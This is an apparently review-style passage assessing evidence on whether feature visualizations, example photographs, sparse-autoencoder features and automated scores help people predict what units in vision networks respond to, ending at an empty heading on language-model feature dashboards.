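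Optimised images and photographs produce different activations even in middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. Differences in only the lowest layers would be harmless, since an optimised cat may have odd colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from one method, one network and the units of its last layer. The forced-choice experiments used units inside the network, where researchers can't use a class to choose which photographs to compare. People predicted the responses of those units well above chance, so the units' optimised images must have had some connection to their responses to photographs.

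Görgün and colleagues found related evidence in other networks when they ran images optimised for ImageNet classes back through the network that had guided the optimisation. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 21% of the images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. One image optimised for "Maltese dog" with a newer method was classified as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. An optimised image can increase the network's output for its intended class but increase the outputs for other classes even more, presumably because it contains patterns unrelated to the target.

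### What optimised images are good for

In both tasks, people did better with feature visualizations than with no references. The images may also suggest ideas that photographs would not, since optimisation can produce things that no photograph shows. For example, Fel and colleagues noticed phantom objects in their images for a vision transformer. They took these as a sign that the network ignores hue, which they attribute to the way engineers usually vary the training images.

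Evidence of this kind is still anecdotal. The experiments measured how well people predict activations, not how many good ideas they have about a unit. In the covered-patch task, a mixture of photographs and optimised images did no better than either alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. That advice fits the evidence well. A misleading image does little harm if researchers use it only to form a hypothesis, which they then test on photographs.

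### Magnitude-constrained optimisation

Newer methods produce more recognisable images than the one in the first experiments. Fel and colleagues developed magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO, for networks on which the older method gives poor results. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. In their notation, the waves are

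z = r · e^(iφ),

with magnitudes r and phases φ. The older method adjusts both. For large networks, it puts much more energy into fine waves than photographs contain, and the image fills with fine-grained clutter. MACO fixes r at the average for natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only φ. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser keeps control of the part that matters most to viewers.

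Fel and colleagues tested MACO with people in the online study with 19 image classes described earlier, a version of the covered-patch task. They analysed answers from 174 participants, after excluding 17 who had scored significantly below chance. Each person answered 57 trials, one for each class in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). One group saw four images made with the older method, two groups saw MACO images, with or without a mask that hides unimportant areas, and a control group saw no visualizations. The control group had been right too often in the pilot, so in the main study the researchers put the less harmful square on another object or another part of the same object, rather than on background.

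Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group with the older images. Compared with no visualization, MACO increased the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. If the control group had been right in 60% of trials, the MACO groups would have been right in about 75% and 79%, respectively.

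Results with the older images didn't differ significantly from those with no visualization, and Fel and colleagues conclude that these images don't help people understand deeper models. But the reported differences imply an advantage of about 0.26, which would raise 60% to 66%. That is almost the same as the significant improvement from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment. Both studies are therefore consistent with a small benefit, which the later one may have been too imprecise to confirm.

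All the units in the MACO experiment stood for whole image classes, so the result may not carry over to units inside a network. *Sparks of Explainability* suggests a parallel study with learned directions in place of individual neurons. More importantly, no group saw photographs, so the experiment shows that MACO improves on the older method but not whether it helps people as much as photographs do.

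### Building images from the statistics of photographs

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives up maximising the activation. It starts from photographs, or patches of them, that activate the unit strongly, and makes a synthetic image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as theirs. To compare the distributions for a channel, the method sorts the n values for each and minimises

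(1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − z′₍ᵢ₎)²,

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest value for the synthetic image and z′₍ᵢ₎ the corresponding average for the photographs. An image full of repeated eyes would have too many high values, so the optimiser no longer gains from repetition. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, to keep irrelevant background out of the image.

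This addresses several of the suspected problems, but the result depends heavily on the photographs. When the researchers mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the set for a class, a separate image–text model recognised the intended class in only 47% of the synthetic images, down from 67%. ResNet-50 itself still classified almost all of them correctly, so its classifications did not reveal the contamination.

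Görgün and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a word or a set of strongly activating patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did better than the other methods in all three parts, but none of them tested prediction. In the other study, 42 people predicted the effect of covering part of an image, for 13 units of ResNet-50. For the nine units inside the network, they were right in 95% of trials with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. These percentages fit 126 answers per method, with 120, 112 and 110 correct, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers.

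Participants scored 87% here even with the older method's images, compared with 67% in the 2021 experiment, which suggests that this version of the task was much easier. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much any of the images helped. It also reports no scores with photographs, although VITAL makes its images for these units from strongly activating patches that researchers could show to participants directly.

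## Replacing human participants with a model

Testing whole networks with people is impractical because of the cost, which Zimmermann and colleagues estimated at 25,000 dollars for GoogLeNet alone. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they have a program take the forced-choice test instead and call its result the machine interpretability score.

Researchers want to replace participants with a model partly to save money. If the model needed little computation to predict how well people will understand each unit, they could also train networks to have units that people understand, and compare new explanation methods without recruiting anyone.

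### How the program takes the test

The program gets the same trial as a participant, with strongly activating references E⁺, weakly activating references E⁻, and two query photographs q⁺ and q⁻. It measures how similar two images look with DreamSim, which uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers and then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned those networks to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

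If f(q, e) is the similarity of a query image q and a reference image e, the similarity of q to a set E of K references is the mean

s(q, E) = (1/K) Σ f(q, e).

For each query, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones,

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻),

and compares the two queries. The probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α · (Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

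The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both queries resemble the strong references equally, p is 0.5, or chance. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images.

The only adjustable number is α, which determines how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. The researchers set it to 0.16 using a random 5% of the units that people had already judged, so that the machine scores would cover about the same range as the human ones. Adjusting only one number leaves little risk of overfitting to the human data.

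The published formula can't produce the paper's reported scores of 0.99 with this value of α. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66. Most likely the program divides by 0.16. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The difference is then 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. Dividing it by 0.16 gives a probability of 92%, compared with 52% from multiplying.

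Scoring all the units of a network takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Most of that time is spent running the ImageNet photographs through the network to find which ones activate each unit most and least.

### Agreement with human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the machine scores with the human scores from the study of nine networks. The correlation was 0.98 for scores averaged over each network's units and 0.80 for individual units.

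The first figure is less impressive than it looks. The comparison has 14 points for nine networks because the human study tested two of them under several conditions, including less extreme query images. People's scores for the nine networks hardly differed in the easy condition, so much of the correlation probably comes from the harder conditions, where the score on any sensible measure should fall. Two older measures of image similarity, LPIPS and DISTS, also reached correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for networks, but only about 0.5 and 0.7 for individual units. Comparing networks therefore barely distinguishes a good measure from a poor one.

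The correlation for individual units is much better evidence. Each human score rests on about 30 answers, so even a perfect prediction of a unit's true difficulty would not match it exactly. To estimate the highest correlation to expect, the researchers simulated 30 new answers per unit 1,000 times, using the unit's measured score as the probability of a correct answer. This gave a ceiling of 0.82. DreamSim's correlation of 0.80 is so close to this that they would need more human answers to tell whether a different similarity measure does better.

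The same program, with the same α, also worked when feature visualizations replaced the photographs as references. Its correlation with human scores was 0.95 for networks. The paper does not report the corresponding figure for individual units.

### Testing units that the score had picked

A measure can fit existing data better than it predicts new data, so the researchers also made predictions before collecting people's answers. For GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they calculated the score of every unit that people had not yet judged and selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high group's average score was 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's was 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then tested these units on 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the setup of the earlier study.

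People did best on the units with the highest machine scores and worst on those with the lowest, and the randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between. Both differences were significant, and people's accuracy was close to the predicted values. Across the new units, the correlation between machine and human scores was 0.85.

Zimmermann and colleagues call this an interventional experiment, but they selected units without changing any of them, so it is better described as a test of predictions made in advance. It shows that the program can find units that people will understand very well or hardly at all. In GoogLeNet, each group of 42 makes up about 0.6% of the units, and choosing from the extremes tends to raise a correlation. The earlier comparison, which found a correlation of 0.80, is better evidence of how well the program ranks the many units in the middle.

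### Seventy million units

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, nearly all from the public library timm. They estimated that doing this with people would cost over a billion dollars. At the rate they had estimated for GoogLeNet, it would cost closer to $250 million, which is still too expensive.

The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Most of the networks were much less than ten points apart, which helps explain why the human study, designed to detect gaps of that size, found no clear differences. The networks differed mainly in their worst units, while the best units were about equally easy in every network, with the 95th percentile around 0.95. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two clusters, one only slightly above 0.5, so an average can hide a group of units that people could hardly predict.

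Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the human study, scores fell with accuracy only for feature visualizations. The newer result doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to understand, because the more accurate networks also differ from the others in design and training data.

Convolutional and linear layers scored slightly higher than most normalisation layers, which rescale the activations of the layer before. Scores also depended on depth: they started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, then rose steadily until they dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers, those with more units, tended to score higher, as would be expected if networks use one unit for several things when they have too few units. When the researchers sorted the convolutional and linear layers into five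 groups by width, the correlation between width and score was 0.94 for the group averages. It was only 0.26 for individual layers, so width accounts for about 7% of the variation among them. The paper's suggestion that wider layers might make a network more interpretable is based on this weak correlation, and width may also be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

They also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training, or 100 passes through the training photographs. The average score rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The researchers suspect that a network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, which helps because a blue image is slightly more likely to show a fish, and later replaces them with complex ones that people find harder to interpret.

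### What the score takes for granted

The program only measures which images look alike and has no step for working out what a unit detects. Yet it predicts people's success about as well as the noise in their answers allows. One explanation is that participants do much the same thing, matching the queries to the references by overall resemblance.

The correlation doesn't prove this. If a unit responds to a clear theme, such as dogs' faces, its top images will usually resemble one another. A participant who works out the theme and a program that only measures resemblance will then succeed and fail on the same units. To tell them apart, an experiment would need trials in which the two strategies give different answers. The units on which people and the program disagree would be a natural place to look. The paper shows images for eight of them, four that people found harder than predicted and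 four easier, but doesn't analyse what they have in common.

Whatever participants do, the formula shows what the score itself measures. Let v(x) be DreamSim's list of numbers for an image x, scaled to length 1, and let m⁺ and m⁻ be the averages of these lists over the strong and the weak references. Because the program averages cosine similarities, the quantity inside σ simplifies to

Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = (v(q⁺) − v(q⁻)) · (m⁺ − m⁻).

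The score is high when the strong query differs from the weak one in the same way as the strong references differ from the weak ones. The unit affects the score only by determining which images serve as the strong and weak queries and references in each trial. For 20 trials, these are 200 photographs from each end of the unit's ranking of more than a million. Two units with the same photographs in the same order at both ends would get the same score, even if they responded quite differently to the photographs in between.

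So a high score shows that a unit's top images look alike and differ from its bottom images. People will probably do well in the forced choice for such a unit, but a high score, from the model or from people, doesn't show that anyone knows what the unit computes. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' faces could both score 0.99.

In the training experiment, the ResNet-50's units scored above chance even before training, when its weights were random. Their top images suggested that they depended strongly on colour. Random filters have not learned to detect anything, but they respond more to some colours than to others, which is enough to make their top images look alike. A person could predict the responses of such units too, so the score is accurate for the task. But success at the task evidently doesn't require the unit to have a function in the network.

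For the same reason, the decline later in training could have another explanation. If a unit learns to recognise an object from any angle and against any background, its top images will look less alike, and its score may fall even though the concept is as easy to name as before. DreamSim should partly allow for this because it builds on networks that capture some of an image's content, but the published results don't show by how much.

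These doubts matter most if engineers train networks to raise the score. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to make that possible with a differentiable version of the score. But they warn that this could produce networks that score well even though people still can't follow how they decide, and that someone might mistake a high score for a reason to trust the network. For instance, training could raise the score by making units respond to plain colours.

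### Answering by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do without learning what a unit responds to. They repeated the forced choice for ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. Participants could learn almost nothing about the unit from these. The researchers kept the weakly activating references, so participants could still reject the query that resembled them.

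For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and for ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results were significantly above chance, so the shortcut that some participants in the first experiment described works, but it accounts for only a small part of the usual scores of around 80%.

Colin and colleagues argue that it also distorts comparisons between networks. In the earlier study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, the order reverses, because people gained about 23 points on ResNet-50 and 26 or 27 on ViT-B/32. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. People could have gained at most 40 points on ResNet-50 and about 46 on ViT-B/32, and they gained roughly 57% of those points on both. It seems safer to conclude that the two networks are about equally easy for people than that the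 ranking has flipped.

The program can use the same shortcut. If the strong references are equally similar to both queries, they cancel out of the formula, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻), which is positive whenever the weak query looks more like the weak references than the strong query does. Dropping the weak references from the formula would remove the shortcut, but the program would no longer model the task people were given. Colin and colleagues changed the human task instead. In one version, participants see where a feature responds in example images and click on the place in a new image where they expect it to respond, so they have no second option to eliminate.

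### Other automatic judges

Other researchers have built measures on the similarity of top images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed such an index before the machine interpretability score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clear the common theme of a set of example images is and whether the set contains several themes, and compares these measures with people's judgements. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the Monosemanticity Score. Neurons with the highest scores respond to nearly interchangeable images, such as close-ups of koalas. The researchers tested the score by putting 1,000 questions to 71 people, with three answers per question, and concluded that it aligns well with "human perception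 of similarity". This conclusion fits what they tested, but perceiving similarity between images is narrower than understanding a neuron.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built an automatic judge that has to put its idea of a feature into words. They adapted a method for language models to features that sparse autoencoders had learned from three vision networks. The procedure has four steps:

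1. A captioning model describes each patch of an image in a sentence.
2. A language model reads the captions for five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and writes down what the feature responds to.
3. A language model, which may be the same one, receives only this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicts the activation on every patch.
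4. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

This is forward simulation with a written explanation in the middle, so resemblance alone is not enough to predict activations. But the language model receives captions instead of the images. If the captions leave out a texture that drives a feature, the feature will get a low score even if a person could understand it at a glance.

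Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method in a user study and compared it with standard measures of sparse autoencoders, including the Monosemanticity Score. The standard measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. The comparison did not include the machine interpretability score, so it is not evidence against that score's ability to predict forced choices. But it suggests that how alike a feature's top images look is different from how well a short description predicts its activations. This difference is a concern if the forced choice mostly rewards resemblance.

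Zimmermann and colleagues had suggested using vision-language models, which process images and text together, to get a description of a unit as well as a number. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, as raters alongside four people. For each of 100 features, the raters saw sets of four synthetic images made by different methods, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The people and both models gave the highest average rating to the method that the paper introduces.

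This is weak evidence that such models can stand in for people, because it comes from only six raters and a handful of methods. The raters also judged whether a set of images had a clear common theme, rather than predicting activations. Images can share a clear theme that has little to do with what the feature responds to in photographs.

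## Single units or learned features

Every test so far, whether taken by people or programs, has been about single units. Units are convenient because the network's design already divides each layer into them and a program can read their activations directly. But nothing in training forces each unit to have one meaning, and polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, had already made Olah and colleagues doubt that single units are the right thing to interpret. If the doubt is justified, some of the low scores in the forced choice come from testing single units. People might do better with features, which are directions that combine the activations of many units.

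### More features than units

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with N units turns every image into N numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with N axes, one for each unit. A feature can point in any direction in that space. The layer's activations are then roughly the sum of the features in the image,

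a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where d_k is the direction of feature k, z_k is its strength in the image, and m can be much larger than N.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features to represent. Dogs' eyes have the direction (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and lettering (0.7, 0.7). A photograph of a shop sign activates both units at 0.7. The first unit responds to both dogs' eyes and lettering, so a person looking at its top images may find no common theme. Someone who reads both units together can recognise the lettering, because it raises both equally. But a photograph with a dog's eye and a wheel, each at a strength of 0.7, produces the same activations as the shop sign. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that any one image contains few of them.

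In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested the summing part of this idea on a vision transformer. The activations for a picture of an elephant with a pink ball were close to the sum of the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, but adding up the pictures' pixels instead did not beat the baseline significantly. Ten examples are few, though, and a network could add up its features and still have fewer features than units.

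### Learning a dictionary of features

If the activations for each image are a sum of a few features, a program can try to recover the features from the activations alone. Researchers call this dictionary learning. The dictionary is the set of feature directions, and the program describes each image's activations as a combination of a few of them.

Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table A with one row for each image and one column for each unit. It looks for two tables, U and W, whose product is as close as possible to A,

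A ≈ UW, with no negative entries in U or W.

Each row of W is a direction, and U records how much of each direction each image contains. Since the directions can add up but not cancel each other out, an image usually contains only a few of them.

A sparse autoencoder looks for features with a small neural network, which calculates the strengths z of the features from the activations a and then rebuilds the activations from z:

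z = max(0, E(a − b)), â = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the directions, while E and b contain further learned values. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |z_k|,

where the first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original and the second grows with the total strength of the features. The list z usually has more entries than a, which gives the autoencoder room for more features than the layer has units. Some newer versions drop the second term and limit the number of active features to about K per input.

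The first human tests of sparse codes used words instead of images. In a version of the intrusion test for topic models, people tried to pick the one word in a group that did not score highly on the same dimension of a language representation as the others. In two studies that Klindt and colleagues list, people were right more often with sparse codes than with dense representations (92% vs. 46% and 71% vs. 57%).

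### Features and units in the forced choice

For images, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared units and learned features in the same forced-choice task. It reports three online experiments with 481 people, covering ResNet-50 and an older convolutional network, VGG16. An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet-50.

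For ResNet-50, the researchers took 80 units from the study of nine networks, spread over 43 layers. For units in convolutional layers, they used the matching channel in the normalisation layer that follows. They then gave each unit a partner feature from the same layer:

1. They collected the 300 photographs that activate the unit most strongly.
2. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations for these photographs, with ten directions.
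3. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.
4. They ranked the photographs by their activation along this direction.

For the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, this procedure might find one direction for each and choose the one for cats because cats are the most common.

Colin and colleagues chose among the ten directions by frequency, which seemed the fairest of the three options they considered. A random choice could have picked up noise, because ten is probably more than the number of patterns that a unit mixes together. Choosing the direction that matters most for the network's decision would have favoured the features, because the units had not been selected for their importance.

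Each trial looked like those in the first experiment. For the units, the researchers drew the strong references at random from the top 150 photographs and the weak ones from the bottom 20. Each person answered 40 trials, either all about units or all about features, and did not know there was another condition.

The first version recruited 560 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. To be included, a person had to get at least five of nine practice trials and four of five catch trials right. The analysis excluded almost a third of the people, leaving 393 across the three experiments (138, 133 and 122), who gave 15,720 answers.

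People who saw features did significantly better than people who saw units in all three experiments, including the one that showed optimised images together with the photographs. Those who saw units scored about as well as participants in the study of nine networks, who were right in about 83% of trials for this network. Any other kind of display could therefore improve on that score by at most about 17 points.

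### Answers that only need the category

Units in the later layers often respond to particular classes, which makes some trials easy even for participants who haven't worked out what the unit detects. If the strongly activating photographs show fish and the weakly activating ones show dogs, a participant can choose the fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales. Colin and colleagues show a trial that participants can answer by elimination, because the unit clearly doesn't detect the monkeys in the weak references, although what it does detect is hard to describe.

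In one experiment, the researchers therefore matched the two sides by category. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strong references and searched the 400 least activating photographs for ten with the same mix of labels. If they found too few, they repeated the search with broader categories, up to three levels above the original labels in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. They excluded one feature because no level gave enough matches.

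With matched categories, scores fell sharply for units in the last of the network's four blocks and fell less for features. The gap between features and units looked larger than before, but the increase was not significant in any test. A statistical model in which the gap depended on how closely the categories matched scored 9,120 on the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity. A simpler model without that dependence scored slightly better, at 9,116 (lower is better).

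The control was only partly successful, as the researchers acknowledge, because many trials matched categories only at a broad level. If the strong references show one breed of dog and the weak ones show other mammals, people may still be able to answer by recognizing the breed. But matching the categories did not shrink the advantage of features over units. If anything, the category shortcut seems to have helped people who saw units and so made the original gap look smaller.

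### Deeper layers and other networks

The advantage of learned features over single units grew with depth in all three experiments on ResNet-50. A likely reason is that units in early layers respond to colours and edges, which are easy to recognise without separation. Later layers have to represent many kinds of object, so a dictionary has more to separate.

The comparison with VGG16 affects how to read the earlier results on larger networks. People found no clear difference between ResNet-50 and VGG16 when they judged single units, but they found ResNet-50 easier to interpret when they judged features. Colin and colleagues relate this to how closely the dictionary's directions line up with single units. The directions line up less closely in ResNet-50, as expected if it spreads its features over more units, so testing units alone misses more of what a person could understand.

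They therefore warn against comparing networks by their units alone, as the study of nine networks did. The warning is reasonable but based on only two networks. The finding that ResNet-50 is less aligned with its units is also only indirect evidence of superposition, and the researchers call its representations "potentially more superposed".

### What the network loses without a feature

Being easy to recognise isn't enough for a good explanation if the network makes no use of the feature. To measure use, Colin and colleagues set the activation along one direction, or of one unit, to zero and calculated how much the network's score for the image fell,

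s = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the feature),

where ℓ is the raw score for the class before the network converts it into a probability. They averaged s over the 300 photographs that activate the feature or unit most.

In the first version, they reported that the network relies significantly more on features than on units in all but one of the layers they compared, and that the difference grows with depth. In the revised version, they claim only that the features are at least as relevant to decisions as the units.

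The more modest claim is the better one, because the test favours combinations of units. If 1,000 units are equally active, switching off one removes a thousandth of the layer's total activation. Switching off a direction that accounts for a third of the activation will probably lower the score more, even if the network never uses that direction as a separate feature. The procedure also chose the direction because it was often the strongest. The result shows that the features aren't irrelevant by-products of the factorisation, but a fair comparison would remove equal amounts of activation when switching off units and features.

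### Judging that images belong together

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compares features and units by how alike their top images look. Its interpretability index is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that most activate a unit or other direction in activation space. The researchers computed it for 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then clustered the activations for all the images with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, and used the centre of each cluster as a direction.

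On average, the directions from K-means had a higher index than the single units. They also scored higher than directions from non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder, whose best average was −0.0188, compared with −0.0159 for K-means. The scale is arbitrary, so only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Separately, the researchers added the activations of two units at a time. Most pairs were less coherent than the better of their two units, but many were more coherent. Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys gave similar results.

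No new participants judged these directions. The index depends on a measure of image similarity, which the researchers checked against people's answers about single units in the study of nine networks. The measure predicted those answers moderately well for early layers (accuracy scores of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well for later ones. The human evidence for the index is therefore limited to single units in early layers.

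A program that took the forced choice did better with the directions than with the units even when the query images were less extreme, although its accuracy fell for both. The advantage therefore does not seem to depend on the most strongly activating images. But the directions also did better than the units in untrained networks, and units of an untrained network had already scored above chance in the automated forced choice. The coherence of these clusters may therefore come from the images and reflect little of what the network has learned.

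The Monosemanticity Score uses all the images, not just the top ones. It is an average of the similarity s(n, m) of every pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit or feature,

MS = Σ r(n, m) s(n, m) / Σ r(n, m), with r(n, m) = a(n) · a(m),

after rescaling the activations a to run from 0 to 1. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs. That would give almost every sparse feature a score near zero, while the reported scores go up to 1.00, so the program presumably divides by the weights.)

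In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, units in the last layer of a CLIP transformer scored 0.0135 on average, with little variation between units. Features from sparse autoencoders averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. When the autoencoder had only as many features as the layer had units, about 90% of the features still scored higher than the units. The researchers conclude that sparsity itself helps separate concepts.

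However, units also score low for another reason. A typical unit has a middling activation on most images, so all pairs of images get similar weights and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. Suppose the 50 images that activate a unit most are all koalas, and the unit is half active on 49,950 others. The koalas make up so little of the total weight that the score is about as low as if they were 50 unrelated pictures. The difference between 0.01 and 0.2 therefore reflects how rarely features are active as well as how coherent their top images are.

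The user study with 71 people avoided this problem by showing only top images. Each question presented two sets, each with the 16 images that most activate one unit or feature, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" When the scores of the two sets differed by less than 0.1, the majority of three people agreed with the score in about 56% of cases, hardly more than chance. When they differed by more than 0.8, the majority agreed in 93.5% of cases according to the paper's main text, but in all 63 cases according to its appendix.

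This is good evidence that people see coherence where the score is high. But the published results break the questions down by the difference in score, not by whether a question compared a unit with a feature. Their support for the claim that features are more coherent therefore depends on the score, which has the bias just described.

### Predicting a new activation is harder

Recognising that images belong together doesn't tell someone how strongly a new image will activate a feature. Someone can see that 16 photographs all show water and still not know whether the feature responds to a puddle, a wet road or a glass on a table. The forced-choice task tests an ability between these two, because participants have to recognise another member of the group but don't have to say how strongly it activates the feature. In the first version of their paper, Colin and colleagues therefore call their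 score only a loose proxy for interpretability.

In a survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, 16 people looked at images for two features of a sparse autoencoder, described what each feature responds to, and then predicted activations from 0 to 2 on a total of 20 new images. Most named the features correctly as "branches" and "water". Their predictions were much less accurate, with an average correlation with the true activations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Accuracy also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for water. A language model that did the same task from captions reached correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water.

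The feature was inactive in six of the 20 images. Seven of the 16 people recognised this in all or nearly all of the six, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests that a vague idea of a feature is enough to name it but not to tell when it is inactive. Two features are far too few for a general conclusion, but the survey is one of the few cases in which the same people did both tasks.

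The automatic measures show the same separation between coherence and predictability on a larger scale. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. The combination with the highest average Monosemanticity Score, 0.106, scored 0.16 on the test in which a language model predicts activations from a written explanation. The combination that did best on that test, with 0.43, had a Monosemanticity Score of 0.001, so ranking by this measure of coherence would have put the features that were easiest to predict almost at the bottom.

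### From easier to better

Even if people can predict features more easily than units, features are not necessarily the better basis, or set of parts, for describing the network. The displays may give features an advantage. A sparse feature is inactive on most images, and the few that activate it tend to be alike, so nine examples can give a fairly complete picture of what activates it. A unit responds to some extent to almost every image, so nine examples show very little of its behaviour.

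Supporters of features can reply that features are useful because there is nothing to explain where they are inactive. This reply holds only if a feature's weaker activations follow the same theme as its strong ones. The forced-choice experiments on features didn't test this with people, and the result with less extreme images comes from a program and from clusters in a small early layer.

Matching each unit with one feature also makes features look like a simpler replacement for units than they are. Suppose that 150 of a unit's 300 top photographs show cats, 100 show cars and 50 show foxes. The matched feature might cover only the cats, and people would probably do very well with it. But they would need two more displays to learn the features for the other 150 photographs, and the comparison leaves out that effort. To understand the whole unit through its features, people would have to learn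 three easy things instead of one hard one.

A dictionary may also leave out part of what the layer computes. For the CLIP transformer, a sparse autoencoder captured 31.3% of the variation in the last layer's activations with one active feature per image, 66.8% with about 20, and 74.9% with 50. An autoencoder with 64 times as many features as the layer has units still missed more than a fifth. Studying only the features doesn't show what the rest contributes. It may be noise or include things that no single direction can represent. Chiaburu and colleagues mention research on concepts that take up several dimensions or that linear directions cannot separate.

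Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee high scores. The autoencoders of Chiaburu and colleagues captured between 89% and 99% of the variation, but their average scores on the test with written explanations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues also list five recent papers that found the features of sparse autoencoders fragile or unreliable. If two dictionaries for the same layer contain different features and people can predict both, we can't tell from their scores which dictionary, if either, describes how the network works.

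Even if learned features are easier to interpret than units, that doesn't prove superposition is the cause. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey et al., 2025) found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are significantly more interpretable than units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They also strongly affect what the network does. All the principal components together reproduce the activations exactly, but there are never more of them than units, so they can't separate more features than the layer has units. Nothing makes them sparse, either. In AlexNet, choosing different axes was enough to improve interpretability.

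The best evidence that features affect a network's output comes from changing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports experiments on a chatbot with an autoencoder attached to the part that processes images. The researchers showed the chatbot a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they turned up a feature whose top images show pencils, the poem became about pencils. They also asked for a one-word description of the white picture while turning up 1,000 features one at a time, and measured how similar the word was to each feature's top images. The similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. A random word and picture score 0.185, and a matching pair scores 0.283.

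This shows that the top images often reveal something about a feature's effect on the output. But the researchers did not also increase the activation of single units, so the experiment can't show that features are better than units for controlling the output. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen notes that a rigorous test of explanations of a neuron's effect on the output will need different methods.

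## Predicting when a language-model feature is active

Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders, and a single autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher usually opens its dashboard, a page with a few statistics and texts on which the feature is active. The researcher looks for a theme in the texts, much as participants in the image experiments looked for one in nine photographs, and may be wrong for the same reasons. Dashboards therefore need to be tested the same way, by checking whether someone who has read the page can predict how the feature will respond to a new text.

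### What a dashboard shows

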